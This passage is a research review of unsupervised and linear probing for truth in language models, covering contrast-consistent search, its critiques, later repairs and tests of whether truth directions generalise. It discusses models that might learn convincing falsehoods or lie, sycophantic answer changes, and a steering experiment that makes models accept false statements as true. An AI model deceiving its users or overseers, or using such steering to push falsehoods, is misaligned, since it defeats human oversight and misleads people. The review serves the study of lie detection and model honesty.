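CCS beat querying by four percentage points on average, but by just under two without T5. Both figures leave out the sixth model, T0, which had trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. A probe trained on one task often worked on another, and probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets.

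In the experiment closest to the question of honesty, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting the model to continue the pattern even if it "knew" better. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when queried fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

The model seems to represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. However, Burns and colleagues note that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the false answers, may have caused the drop. The result also depended on where they placed the probe. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. CCS stayed accurate on the encoder's hidden states, but its accuracy on the decoder's fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as large a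 drop as with querying.

### The appeal of a probe without labels

CCS improves accuracy only modestly, but it drew interest because Burns and colleagues were concerned about future models that answer questions people cannot check. If developers reward answers that look right to human raters, they may train a model to produce convincing falsehoods, and more ratings of the same kind won't correct this.

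A probe trained on human labels has a similar weakness. Where the labellers are right, "this is true" and "a person would call this true" apply to the same statements, so the training data cannot show which the probe has learned. The two differ only where people are wrong, which is where a probe would be most useful. CCS seemed to avoid this problem because it uses logic instead of human judgement. Burns and colleagues suggested it might even expose an AI system that had learned to lie, such as one trained to play Diplomacy, a board game that rewards deceiving other players. They did not test it on deliberate lies because they lacked a suitable test at the time.

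### Why the loss does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the logical rule is much less selective than it appears. Let h be any yes-no feature of a question, with the value 1 or 0. It could be whether the question has an even number of letters. Now take a probe with p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h:

- consistency term: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0
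- confidence term: min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0
- averaged answer: ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

The probe has a perfect loss, and its "answers" report whether the number of letters is even.

A further theorem covers probes with imperfect scores. Take a probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 for some pair, and replace these values with 0.1 and 0.8. The answer changes from "yes" to "no", but the two values are just as consistent and just as far from 0.5. By making such swaps on chosen questions, we can turn any CCS probe into one that gives any set of answers we like, with the same loss. (This requires a small correction to the confidence term, which in its original form favours values near 0 over values near 1.)

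Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems prove only that such probes exist. These probes may not be linear, and training may not find them. Requiring a linear probe can be a weak safeguard on the training data, because 600 contrast pairs with a single prompt are few enough for a linear probe to sort in almost any way. On new questions, only features that the model represents in a regular way should work, which probably excludes the number of letters. But truth is unlikely to be the only feature left, and the loss does not favor it, so the result depends on which feature training happens to find.

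### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds when another feature competes with the right answer. They mainly used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and the basic task was to judge whether a film review was positive or negative. Alongside CCS, they tested two standard methods that don't use logical consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means sorts data into clusters. They applied both to the difference between the two hidden states in each pair.

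They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS, PCA and k-means all classified the reviews well on the original prompts, but their accuracy fell to about 50% on the altered ones. PCA and k-means sorted the altered prompts by the added word instead. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, did the same, some of them perfectly.

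A more realistic prompt used an opinion as the distractor. It introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

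Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the label at the end of the text matches the word in Alice's sentence. This simpler feature would explain the result as well as a representation of Alice's beliefs would. Under either explanation, the probes had not found the right answer, although a probe trained with labels still could.

In another test, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. It showed her classifying texts correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while classifying other topics well. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer. This is the weakest of the three results, since T5-FLAN-XXL did not show the effect.

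The wording of the prompt affected the results even without a planted distractor. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, the methods did better on Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. Such an instruction should not change the model's knowledge, so a probe that read that knowledge directly should have been less sensitive to the instruction.

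In a post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues were over 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly useful for aligning AI systems with human intentions. They were about 70% confident that the same was true of consistency-based methods more broadly.

### How a distractor survives, and a repair

In the Banana experiment, both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detected "Banana" would give them the same probability, and the consistency term would be large. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* how the word can still affect the probe. A model may represent combinations of features, such as "positive" followed by "Banana", and subtracting one overall average does not remove these.

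Suppose that along some direction, the hidden states for "positive" and "negative" differ by 3 when "Banana" follows and by 1 when "Shed" follows. The average difference is 2, so subtracting the averages leaves a difference of +1 for the Banana pairs and −1 for the Shed pairs. A probe along this direction can give opposite answers to the two texts in every pair, as the loss requires, even though its final answers depend only on the added word.

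In their repair, cluster normalisation, they average the two hidden states in each pair, group pairs with similar averages, and then subtract separate averages within each group. In the example, they subtract 3 from the Banana pairs and 1 from the Shed pairs, which leaves nothing for the probe to use. Each pair contains one true and one false text, so truth should cancel out in the pair's average, and the grouping should not remove it.

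They tested the repair mainly on Mistral-7B. For the test of prompt wording, they used CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements.

| Test | CCS | CCS, repaired | PCA | PCA, repaired | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| Prompt about a careful professor | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

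The repair recovered much of the lost accuracy when a distractor was present, although it barely helped PCA when the distractor was Alice's opinion. It did not reduce sensitivity to the prompt, and Laurito and colleagues state that it cannot separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character the model simulates. Their results also suggest that Farquhar and colleagues' findings depend on the model. The distractors generally had weaker effects on the models Laurito and colleagues tested, and they could not reproduce the result about companies on any of three models.

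### How much the logic contributes

If CCS worked because truth is logically consistent, methods that ignore consistency should do worse. Burns and colleagues' own results cast doubt on this explanation. Their version of PCA averaged 70.1% accuracy, only 1.1 points below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

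Part of the explanation lies in how CCS reaches its answers. It answers "yes" when the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−) is above 0.5, which is the same as p(x+) > p(x−). Since the sigmoid always rises, this reduces to

w·(h+ − h−) > 0

where h+ and h− are the adjusted hidden states. The answer thus depends only on the difference between the two hidden states, which is what PCA uses too.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, used this observation to design another loss. It favours directions along which the two hidden states in each pair are far apart but the midpoints of the pairs are close together. Across five datasets, it averaged 75.6% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for CCS and 73.1% for PCA. However, Fry and colleagues used labels to choose the weight given to each goal, so the gain is hard to credit to an unsupervised method.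 Probes with random weights averaged 63.9%, so the contrast pairs alone provide a fair amount of the accuracy.

They also advise against reading CCS outputs as probabilities. On one set of questions, CCS gave more extreme outputs for UnifiedQA's encoder than for its decoder, but it was right 52% of the time on the encoder and 98% on the decoder. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still says the output can be interpreted as a model's internal estimate of truth.

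In the clearest test of the loss, *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7b with one loss term at a time.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Burns and colleagues added the confidence term to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, but the term also turned out to largely determine which direction the probe finds. Schouten and Bloem found that it pulls the probe towards directions along which the hidden states vary a lot. This supports the claim that CCS finds whatever is most prominent. When researchers build the contrast pairs well, the most prominent difference is often whether the answer is right.

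Schouten and Bloem replaced the loss with a calculation that has an exact solution. It finds directions along which the sum of the two hidden states in a pair is small relative to how much the hidden states vary. The accuracy was about the same as that of CCS, but the result no longer depended on the random starting values. With CCS, that dependence had caused accuracy to range from 49% to 90% between runs on one dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

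The calculation also gives a score for each direction, which may be its main benefit. One high score suggests that the pairs isolate a single feature, while several similar scores suggest they may not. On a dataset about causes and effects, where CCS usually did little better than chance, two directions stood out. Someone had to inspect the examples to discover that the highest-scoring one tracked whether the proposed event was pleasant or unpleasant. The next one predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. The model therefore had relevant information, but an unsupervised method that takes the top direction would have returned the sentiment direction as truth.

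### Changing the target

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, took a different approach to the problem that Farquhar and colleagues had raised. Burns is one of the co-authors. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another:

score = α · (sum of log P(label | its example and all the other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions)

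The constant α sets the balance between the two parts of the score. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same maths problem, both labelled "true". The method starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, usually keeping changes that raise the score. Labels based on an arbitrary feature should score badly unless the model can work out the pattern from the examples.

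They compared their method with CCS on three tasks, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters for maths and 70 billion for the other two.

| Task | CCS | Coherence method |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% |

On the first two tasks, training on the correct labels gave only about one point more than the coherence method (78.1% and 92.0%). The comparison with CCS somewhat favors the coherence method, which fine-tuned the language model, while CCS left the model unchanged and fitted only a linear probe. Wen and colleagues could not check whether the benchmarks were in Llama's training text, though they offer other evidence that such overlap does not explain their results.

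The method fails when the concept is not already prominent in the model. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and accuracy was no better than chance. Nobody could have guessed that preference without labels, so any method that doesn't use them has the same limit. A more serious concern here is that a character's opinions can also be predicted from one another. Farquhar and colleagues had expected this difficulty to persist, because representing what many different groups believe is useful to a model trained on internet text. For the same reason, they doubted Burns's suggestion that there might be few enough of these sets of beliefs to list them and pick out the model's own.

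The coherence method also queries the model, since it uses only the model's output probabilities. Its success therefore cannot show that hidden states contain something the outputs lack. If anything, it supports Villuri and colleagues' criticism that a model's plain answers are a poor guide to what its output probabilities contain. Plain queries were often no better than guessing on these three tasks.

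### A harder set of tests in 2026

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual benchmarks make these methods look better than they are. In those benchmarks, truth tends to be the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built tests that lacked each of these conditions and ran them on Llama 3.1 models.

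In one test, the model compared a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem after reading that a professor favoured one, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation or verb tense of one solution had much smaller effects, which fits the idea that prominence matters. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA here, so the gains Laurito and colleagues reported may not carry over to other tasks.

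One test used a set of political statements, with a prompt asking whether each was factually correct. Nearly all the methods that had no labels for the task gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exception was a combination of many PCA directions.

Unequal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions in the training set cause a problem for CCS, which subtracts separate averages from the texts ending in "True" and those ending in "False" to remove the effect of those words. If every solution is correct, all the texts ending in "True" are true and all those ending in "False" are false, so the subtraction should remove truth as well. CCS and PCA did get significantly worse in this case. But they did as well as usual, or better, when every solution was incorrect, even though the same reasoning applies.

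The test with unanswerable questions bears most directly on hallucination. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the maths problems and middling scores to the political judgements. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but all of them were about as confident about the political judgements as about the maths.

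CCS is badly suited to separating a model that knows the answer from one that registers uncertainty, which is the distinction that matters most for explaining hallucinations. This is partly because the CCS loss is high whenever a probe gives both members of a pair a probability near one half, and a model that is guessing should produce those values.

Combining several methods, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, sometimes helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

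### What a result without labels can count for

A high CCS score is still useful evidence that a model's hidden states already contain a prominent feature that matches the correct answers. An ordinary probe might learn facts, or the typical style of a correct answer, from its labels. CCS is unlikely to do this, because it uses labels only to decide which end of its scale means "true". It still depends on human choices, however. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that it needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases, and the experiments with Alice show that its results can depend heavily on the text around those cases.

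A low score from contrast-consistent search is weak evidence that a model doesn't represent truth, since labelled probes often succeeded on the same hidden states. A high score doesn't establish that the feature is the model's own belief either. When what Alice says, what the professor says and the facts all agree, a probe for any of them would score equally well.

Most of the tests also provide little evidence about hallucination. Judging a film review or the topic of a passage requires no recall, because the text is in the prompt. When a model states someone's birthday and CCS disagrees with the answer, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the model or the probe is wrong. Researchers can make the probe's output more credible by repeating the test with different prompts, checking whether a distractor changes the output, and confirming that the contrast pairs isolate a single feature,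 but they still need questions with known answers to establish that the probe is right.

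## Whether truth directions hold across topics, negations and tasks

A probe that detects truth should keep working when the topic, wording or task changes. To test this, researchers train the probe on one set of labelled statements and score it on another set that differs in a known way.

### From number comparisons to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark wrote statements that their models were very likely to understand. The statements covered cities, Spanish words ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", which is false) and the sizes of numbers. They negated some statements with "not" and joined others with "and" or "or". They also tested their probes on three larger, messier datasets from earlier research.

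Since a language model learns to predict text, a probe might detect probable text instead of truth. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about Spanish words. For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, so false statements tended to be more probable than true ones.

To test whether truth probes detect only how probable a text is, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on 10,000 pieces of non-factual text, each ending in either the most probable token or the 100th most probable. This probe did well on statements about Spanish words but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements are not generally more probable than false ones. Probes trained on true and false statements did better overall, so they must have detected more than probability.

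In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on statements comparing the size of two numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements. This held for logistic regression, difference of means and contrast-consistent search. The two sets of statements share almost no vocabulary, so wording can hardly explain the result.

### Making a model accept a false statement

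The difference-of-means probe uses the direction from the average hidden state of false statements to that of true ones. In the larger models, it classifies statements about as well as logistic regression, but the two methods can find different directions. Suppose that truth moves a hidden state along (1, 0), and that an unrelated feature, such as the length of a city's name, moves it along (1, 1). Logistic regression will favour a direction like (1, −1), because the unrelated feature doesn't affect the score along that direction. The difference of means gives (1, 0), because the unrelated feature averages out. Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state is the way to change what the model treats as true.

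Marks and Tegmark gave the models two Spanish statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and a further one to label. They then added w to the hidden states at the end of each false statement, scaled so that the probe would see an average false statement turn into an average true one. To measure the effect, they used

effect = (D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

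D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". If D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and adding w to the false statements raises their D to 0.42, the effect is the rise of 1.02 divided by the original gap of 1.2, or 0.85. An effect of 1 means that, after the change, the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. The reverse experiment subtracted w from true statements.

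| Training data and method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
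| "Larger" and "smaller", difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities made the models treat wrong translations as correct. This is strong evidence that the models use something the two topics share.

The last row makes it less certain that the shared feature is truth. A direction learned from probable and improbable text had an effect of 0.70 in the smaller model, although the corresponding probe was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability are closely correlated for Spanish words. Repeating the experiment on negated statements, where the correlation is reversed, would help separate truth from probability.

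Adding "smaller than" number comparisons to the difference-of-means probe's training data made the probe more accurate on Spanish words, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it reduced the effect of adding the probe's direction from 0.71 to 0.26. The best direction for detecting truth is evidently not always the best one for changing the model's true-or-false output.

### The trouble with "not"

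In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and contrast-consistent search, and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. Classifiers trained on plain statements failed on statements containing "not". The tests used the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, according to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the paper. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue on conceptual grounds that these methods would probably fail even if models have beliefs.

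One possible cause is a feature that Marks and Tegmark call close association, such as the link between Paris and France. A probe that detects only this association would get every plain statement right and every negated one wrong. Training on both kinds of statement should help, because the association then no longer predicts the label. When Marks and Tegmark added negated statements about cities to the training data, the probes improved, mostly on negated statements about Spanish words.

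Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that models represent truth along two directions. One separates true from false whatever the form of the sentence. The other depends on polarity, meaning whether the sentence is plain or negated. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything unrelated to truth, the hidden state is then roughly

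h = t·g + t·n·q

where g is the general direction and q the polarity-dependent one. True and false plain statements separate along g + q, while negated ones separate along g − q. If a difference-of-means probe learns g + q from plain statements, the average gap between its scores for true and false negated statements is

2(g + q)·(g − q) = 2(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²)

The probe therefore works on negated statements if g is longer than q. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if q is longer, it classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

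Bürger and colleagues learned g, the general truth direction, from both plain and negated statements, which lets a classifier separate it from the direction that flips under negation. They found the same structure in Llama and Gemma models. Their classifier was about 94% accurate on simple facts. According to their conference slides, it was 93.8% accurate on 52 scenarios in which the model itself might lie. An earlier summary of *Truth is Universal* gives 95% for those scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search.

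A reader of that summary asked whether the general direction might be a mixture of other features, including some that would reverse if the statements were in, say, French. Bürger replied that the researchers could not rule this out, because nobody can test every change of setting. But he pointed out that the direction, learned from short sentences on a few topics, had carried over to new topics, new sentence types and longer scenarios.

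### Polarity and truth at different depths

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) suspected that earlier findings depended on the single layer that researchers had probed. They trained a linear probe at every layer of four small Llama and Gemma models. Their main results come from the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tasks require progressively more steps.

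| Task | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Recall one fact | "The city of Paris is in France." |
| F1 | Recall one fact and handle "not" | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." |
| F2 | Recall two facts and combine them | Two F0 statements joined by "and" |
| F3 | Count over two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." |
| F4 | Count over five cities | As F3, with a longer list |
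| F5 | Make two counts over six cities | A list with two German cities and one Greek city, for instance |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | "37 + 15 = 52." |
| A2 | Two operations | "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48." |
| A3 | Three operations | "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13." |

By layer 4, a probe trained on F0 separated true from false F0 statements almost perfectly. But on the negated statements of F1, the same probe had an AUROC close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, where chance would be 0.5. It ranked nearly every false negated statement above nearly every true one, so it was detecting a strong signal that did not match truth across both sets. In the middle layers, the reversal disappeared, and probes trained on F0 also worked on F1.

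To explain the change, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the hidden states each of Bürger's two directions explained. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-dependent direction, whose share was falling. This matches the formula for the gap, which predicts that the probe is reversed while q is longer than g and works once g is longer.

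The two-direction structure therefore looks like a stage in the model's processing. Early layers seem to represent roughly whether the city and country belong together. Later layers combine this with the "not" to represent whether the whole sentence is true, and layer 12 falls in the transition. Marks and Tegmark saw signs of the same process in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions separating true from false statements about cities were opposite for plain and negated sentences in early layers, then at right angles, and then the same in later layers.

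This resolves much of the dispute over negation. Probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones in some layers, but the model may still have a representation of truth that covers both.

### Instructions and reasoning steps

Most researchers had given their models bare statements. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements with "Is the following correct?" before them and "Answer:" after them. With this wording, the probes' directions for the three recall tasks, F0 to F2, were almost perpendicular to those for bare statements. Several differently worded instructions produced directions very similar to one another.

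The instruction improved some kinds of transfer. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic already separated true from false statements in F0 to F2 well, and the instruction raised its average AUROC from 0.96 to 1.0. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly without the instruction but reached 0.96 with it. Placing a meaningless sentence or "Read the following sentence" before the statement did not have this effect, so the extra words alone do not explain the improvement.

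However, the instruction may change what the probe detects. Marks and Tegmark found that when a model is about to label a statement, the hidden states at the end of the prompt directly encode its prediction. A probe placed at "Answer:" may therefore detect the "yes" or "no" the model is about to give, which is much like asking the model. Consistent with this explanation, when Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed "Answer:" in one control, the directions again closely resembled those for bare statements.

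More reasoning steps made truth much harder to detect. A probe trained and tested on F3 had an AUROC of about 1, compared with about 0.82 for one trained and tested on F4. Most of the drop came when the list grew from two cities to three. With two cities, the model can just check whether both are in the named country, but with three or more it has to count. A probe trained on F3 scored even lower on F4, at 0.57. In arithmetic, probes trained on two-step problems scored below 0.65 on three-step ones.

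The probes may have failed because the models couldn't do the harder tasks, rather than because they represent truth differently in them. If an 8-billion-parameter model can't count the German cities in a list without writing anything down, its hidden states contain no correct verdict for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' own answers, so they cannot say how often this was the cause. It can't fully explain the failure on F4, because a probe trained on F4 recovered a fair amount of information that the F3 probe missed. The harder statements were also longer, and all the models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters.

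### Unfamiliar wording

A probe can also fail because the wording is unusual. Haller and colleagues added typing errors or stray punctuation to statements, negated them, rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. To measure how far each version was from familiar text, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

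Perplexity is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens in a text. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. For one family of models with public training data, perplexity was closely related to how often a statement's phrases occurred in that data, which supports using perplexity as a measure of familiarity.

Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on each altered version, so training on one wording and testing on another can't explain a lower score. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B began with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but the scores fell as perplexity rose. The same happened on three other sets of questions and across four families of models. Probes for larger Llama models were no more robust, and perhaps less. On the exam questions, scores fell even for questions the model could answer correctly in their original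 form.

P(True), the model's estimate of how likely a statement is to be true, fell more steeply than the probes' scores did, which suggests that the alterations make the statements harder for the model to judge at all. Heavy typing errors and machine translation can obscure a sentence's meaning, and a model that misreads a sentence will represent the truth of the wrong claim. The results show that truth is harder to decode from unfamiliar text, but not how much of the loss comes from misreading. The problem may also matter less for hallucinations, which a model writes in its own, presumably familiar, wording.

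### Training on many datasets

If a probe learns the peculiarities of its training set, more varied training data should help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, collected 49 datasets covering 17 types of task. The hyperplane is the flat boundary a linear probe draws between true and false.

The researchers first trained a probe for Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA alone. It was 82% accurate on new questions from that set but averaged only 54% on eight datasets from other tasks, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 types of task and tested them on the same eight, which covered trivia and science questions, summaries and story endings. The table shows average accuracy on tasks absent from the training data. To query the models, they asked them whether each answer was correct.

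| Model | Query | Probability of the answer | Difference-of-means probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.8% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 72.7% | 66.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.1% | 64.3% | 77.1% |

The variety of datasets mattered far more than the number of examples from each. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. However, 70% is well below the near-perfect scores for simple statements, and for Llama 2 13B the probe scored only slightly higher than the query.

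The way the researchers obtained wrong answers may also have helped the probes. For many datasets, including trivia questions, the right answers came from the dataset, while GPT-4 wrote convincing false ones. A probe could do well on several test sets by recognising GPT-4's style, without detecting truth. This can't explain all the results, because the three sets of story and sentence endings come with their own wrong options, and the Llama 2 7B probe was 60% to 73% accurate on those.

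### Different kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared statements that are true by definition, by logic, as a matter of observation, within a work of fiction, or as a widely shared ethical judgement. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these kinds also worked well on the others. The fictional statements included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true only in a story, so the signal is not limited to facts about the real world.

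The same probes scored close to chance (AUROC about 0.55) on two other tests. In one, the model either kept its original answer to a science question or changed it to match the user's stated opinion. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and true statements counted as lies because they broke the expectation of dishonesty. A probe that tracked literal truth should have scored close to 0 on the second test, because the labels were reversed. The near-chance score suggests that the instruction disrupted the signal itself.

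When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all these sets together, it worked on each of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside more specific ones, and that training on a single set often fails to find it.

A direction that separates true from false statements in every setting is weak evidence that the model has a single representation of truth. Suppose a model represents the truth of arithmetic statements along one direction, a, and the truth of geographical statements along a perpendicular direction, b. If each kind of statement varies only along its own direction, a probe along a + b will classify both kinds correctly, even though the model has no representation of truth common to both. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

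A steering experiment on Llama 3.1 8B measured how strongly the model preferred the right answer to a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. Steering along specific truth directions increased the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, while steering along the general truth direction reduced them by about 7%. The specific directions mainly strengthened answers that were already right and did very little when the model initially preferred the wrong one. These effects are small, but they are some evidence against the idea that a general truth direction controls what the model answers.

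Angles between directions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, take nearly perpendicular directions as a sign that models have no shared truth signal. Take two probes, (1, 5) and (1, −5), and hidden states that vary only in their first number. The cosine similarity of the probes is −0.92, so they appear to be almost opposite, yet they rank every statement in the same order. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each direction by how much the hidden states vary along it:

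similarity = (u·Σw) / √((u·Σu)(w·Σw))

Here u and w are the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the hidden states vary together. In the example, this similarity is 1. Across the datasets tested, it explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. How well probes transfer is therefore better evidence than the angle between them.

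### Why a text predictor would represent truth

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose that models learn to represent truth, even though it isn't part of the training objective, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. After a false statement, a model can predict the following text better if it assigns a higher probability to more false statements. Azaria and Mitchell had made a similar argument with their example of the Earth and the sun.

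The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked the status of each event. They marked about 2.1% of the events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice as often as chance would predict. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the labels record whether the article says an event took place. "The talks did not take place" can be a true sentence even if it contains an event labeled false.

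To study the mechanism, Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy world of subjects, each with one correct attribute. Every training text had the form

subject 1, attribute 1, subject 2, attribute 2

An example would be "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes were correct. Otherwise, both were random. A model that remembers the facts can predict the second attribute, but it does better if it first checks whether the first attribute was correct. If so, it should be confident about the second, and if not, it should spread its probability over all the attributes. When there are many possible attributes, the benefit of this check is

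H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The benefit is one bit per text when ρ is 0.5, but only about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

The researchers trained a single-layer transformer on such texts, with ρ at 0.99 and 512 possible subjects and attributes. The model learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches of training examples, it had memorised the facts and completed more than 99% of the true texts correctly. By then, it also predicted the correct second attribute in false texts, where that was a mistake. After about 7,500 batches, true and false texts suddenly became linearly separable in its hidden states. At about the same time, the model became less confident after a false first statement.

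A simplified version of the model shows how this can work. The layer adds two vectors, one for the first subject and one for the first attribute. With all their coefficients set to 1, the vectors are

- subject vector: (predicted attribute) − (subject)
- attribute vector: (subject that this attribute belongs to) − (attribute)

For the statement that France's capital is Paris, the subject vector is Paris minus France and the attribute vector is France minus Paris, so they sum to zero. For the statement that France's capital is Rome, the sum is Paris minus France plus Italy minus Rome, which has length 2 if the four vectors are perpendicular and each has length 1.

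The model then normalises the hidden state by dividing it by its length. Suppose the part that predicts Churchill's nationality has length 1 and is perpendicular to this remainder. That part keeps its full length after a true statement but shrinks to 1/√(1 + 2²), or about 0.45, after a false one, which makes the prediction less confident. A mismatch between the model's stored knowledge and the input text thus becomes a signal of falsehood.

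Larger models showed some of the predicted behaviour. Ravfogel and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B gave the correct final word of a factual sentence about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the average difference between true and false hidden states tended to restore some of that probability. These results don't show that Llama uses the toy model's mechanism, which the researchers present as only one way truth encoding could arise.

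The theory also leaves partly open whether truth directions are universal. The researchers trained small transformers on ordinary sentences about one type of fact at a time, such as where people work. The two phases appeared again, but the experiment could not show whether a model would use the same signal for workplaces, capitals and arithmetic.

### Truth of a statement and correctness of an answer

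In the middle and later layers of the models tested, a single direction can separate true from false statements across many topics, sentence forms and kinds of truth. For this to work, the model has to know the facts and be able to check the statement in few steps, and the wording and prompt should be reasonably close to those in the training data. No single direction works across all layers, prompts and tasks. Even where a direction does transfer, it is uncertain whether models use a single truth feature.

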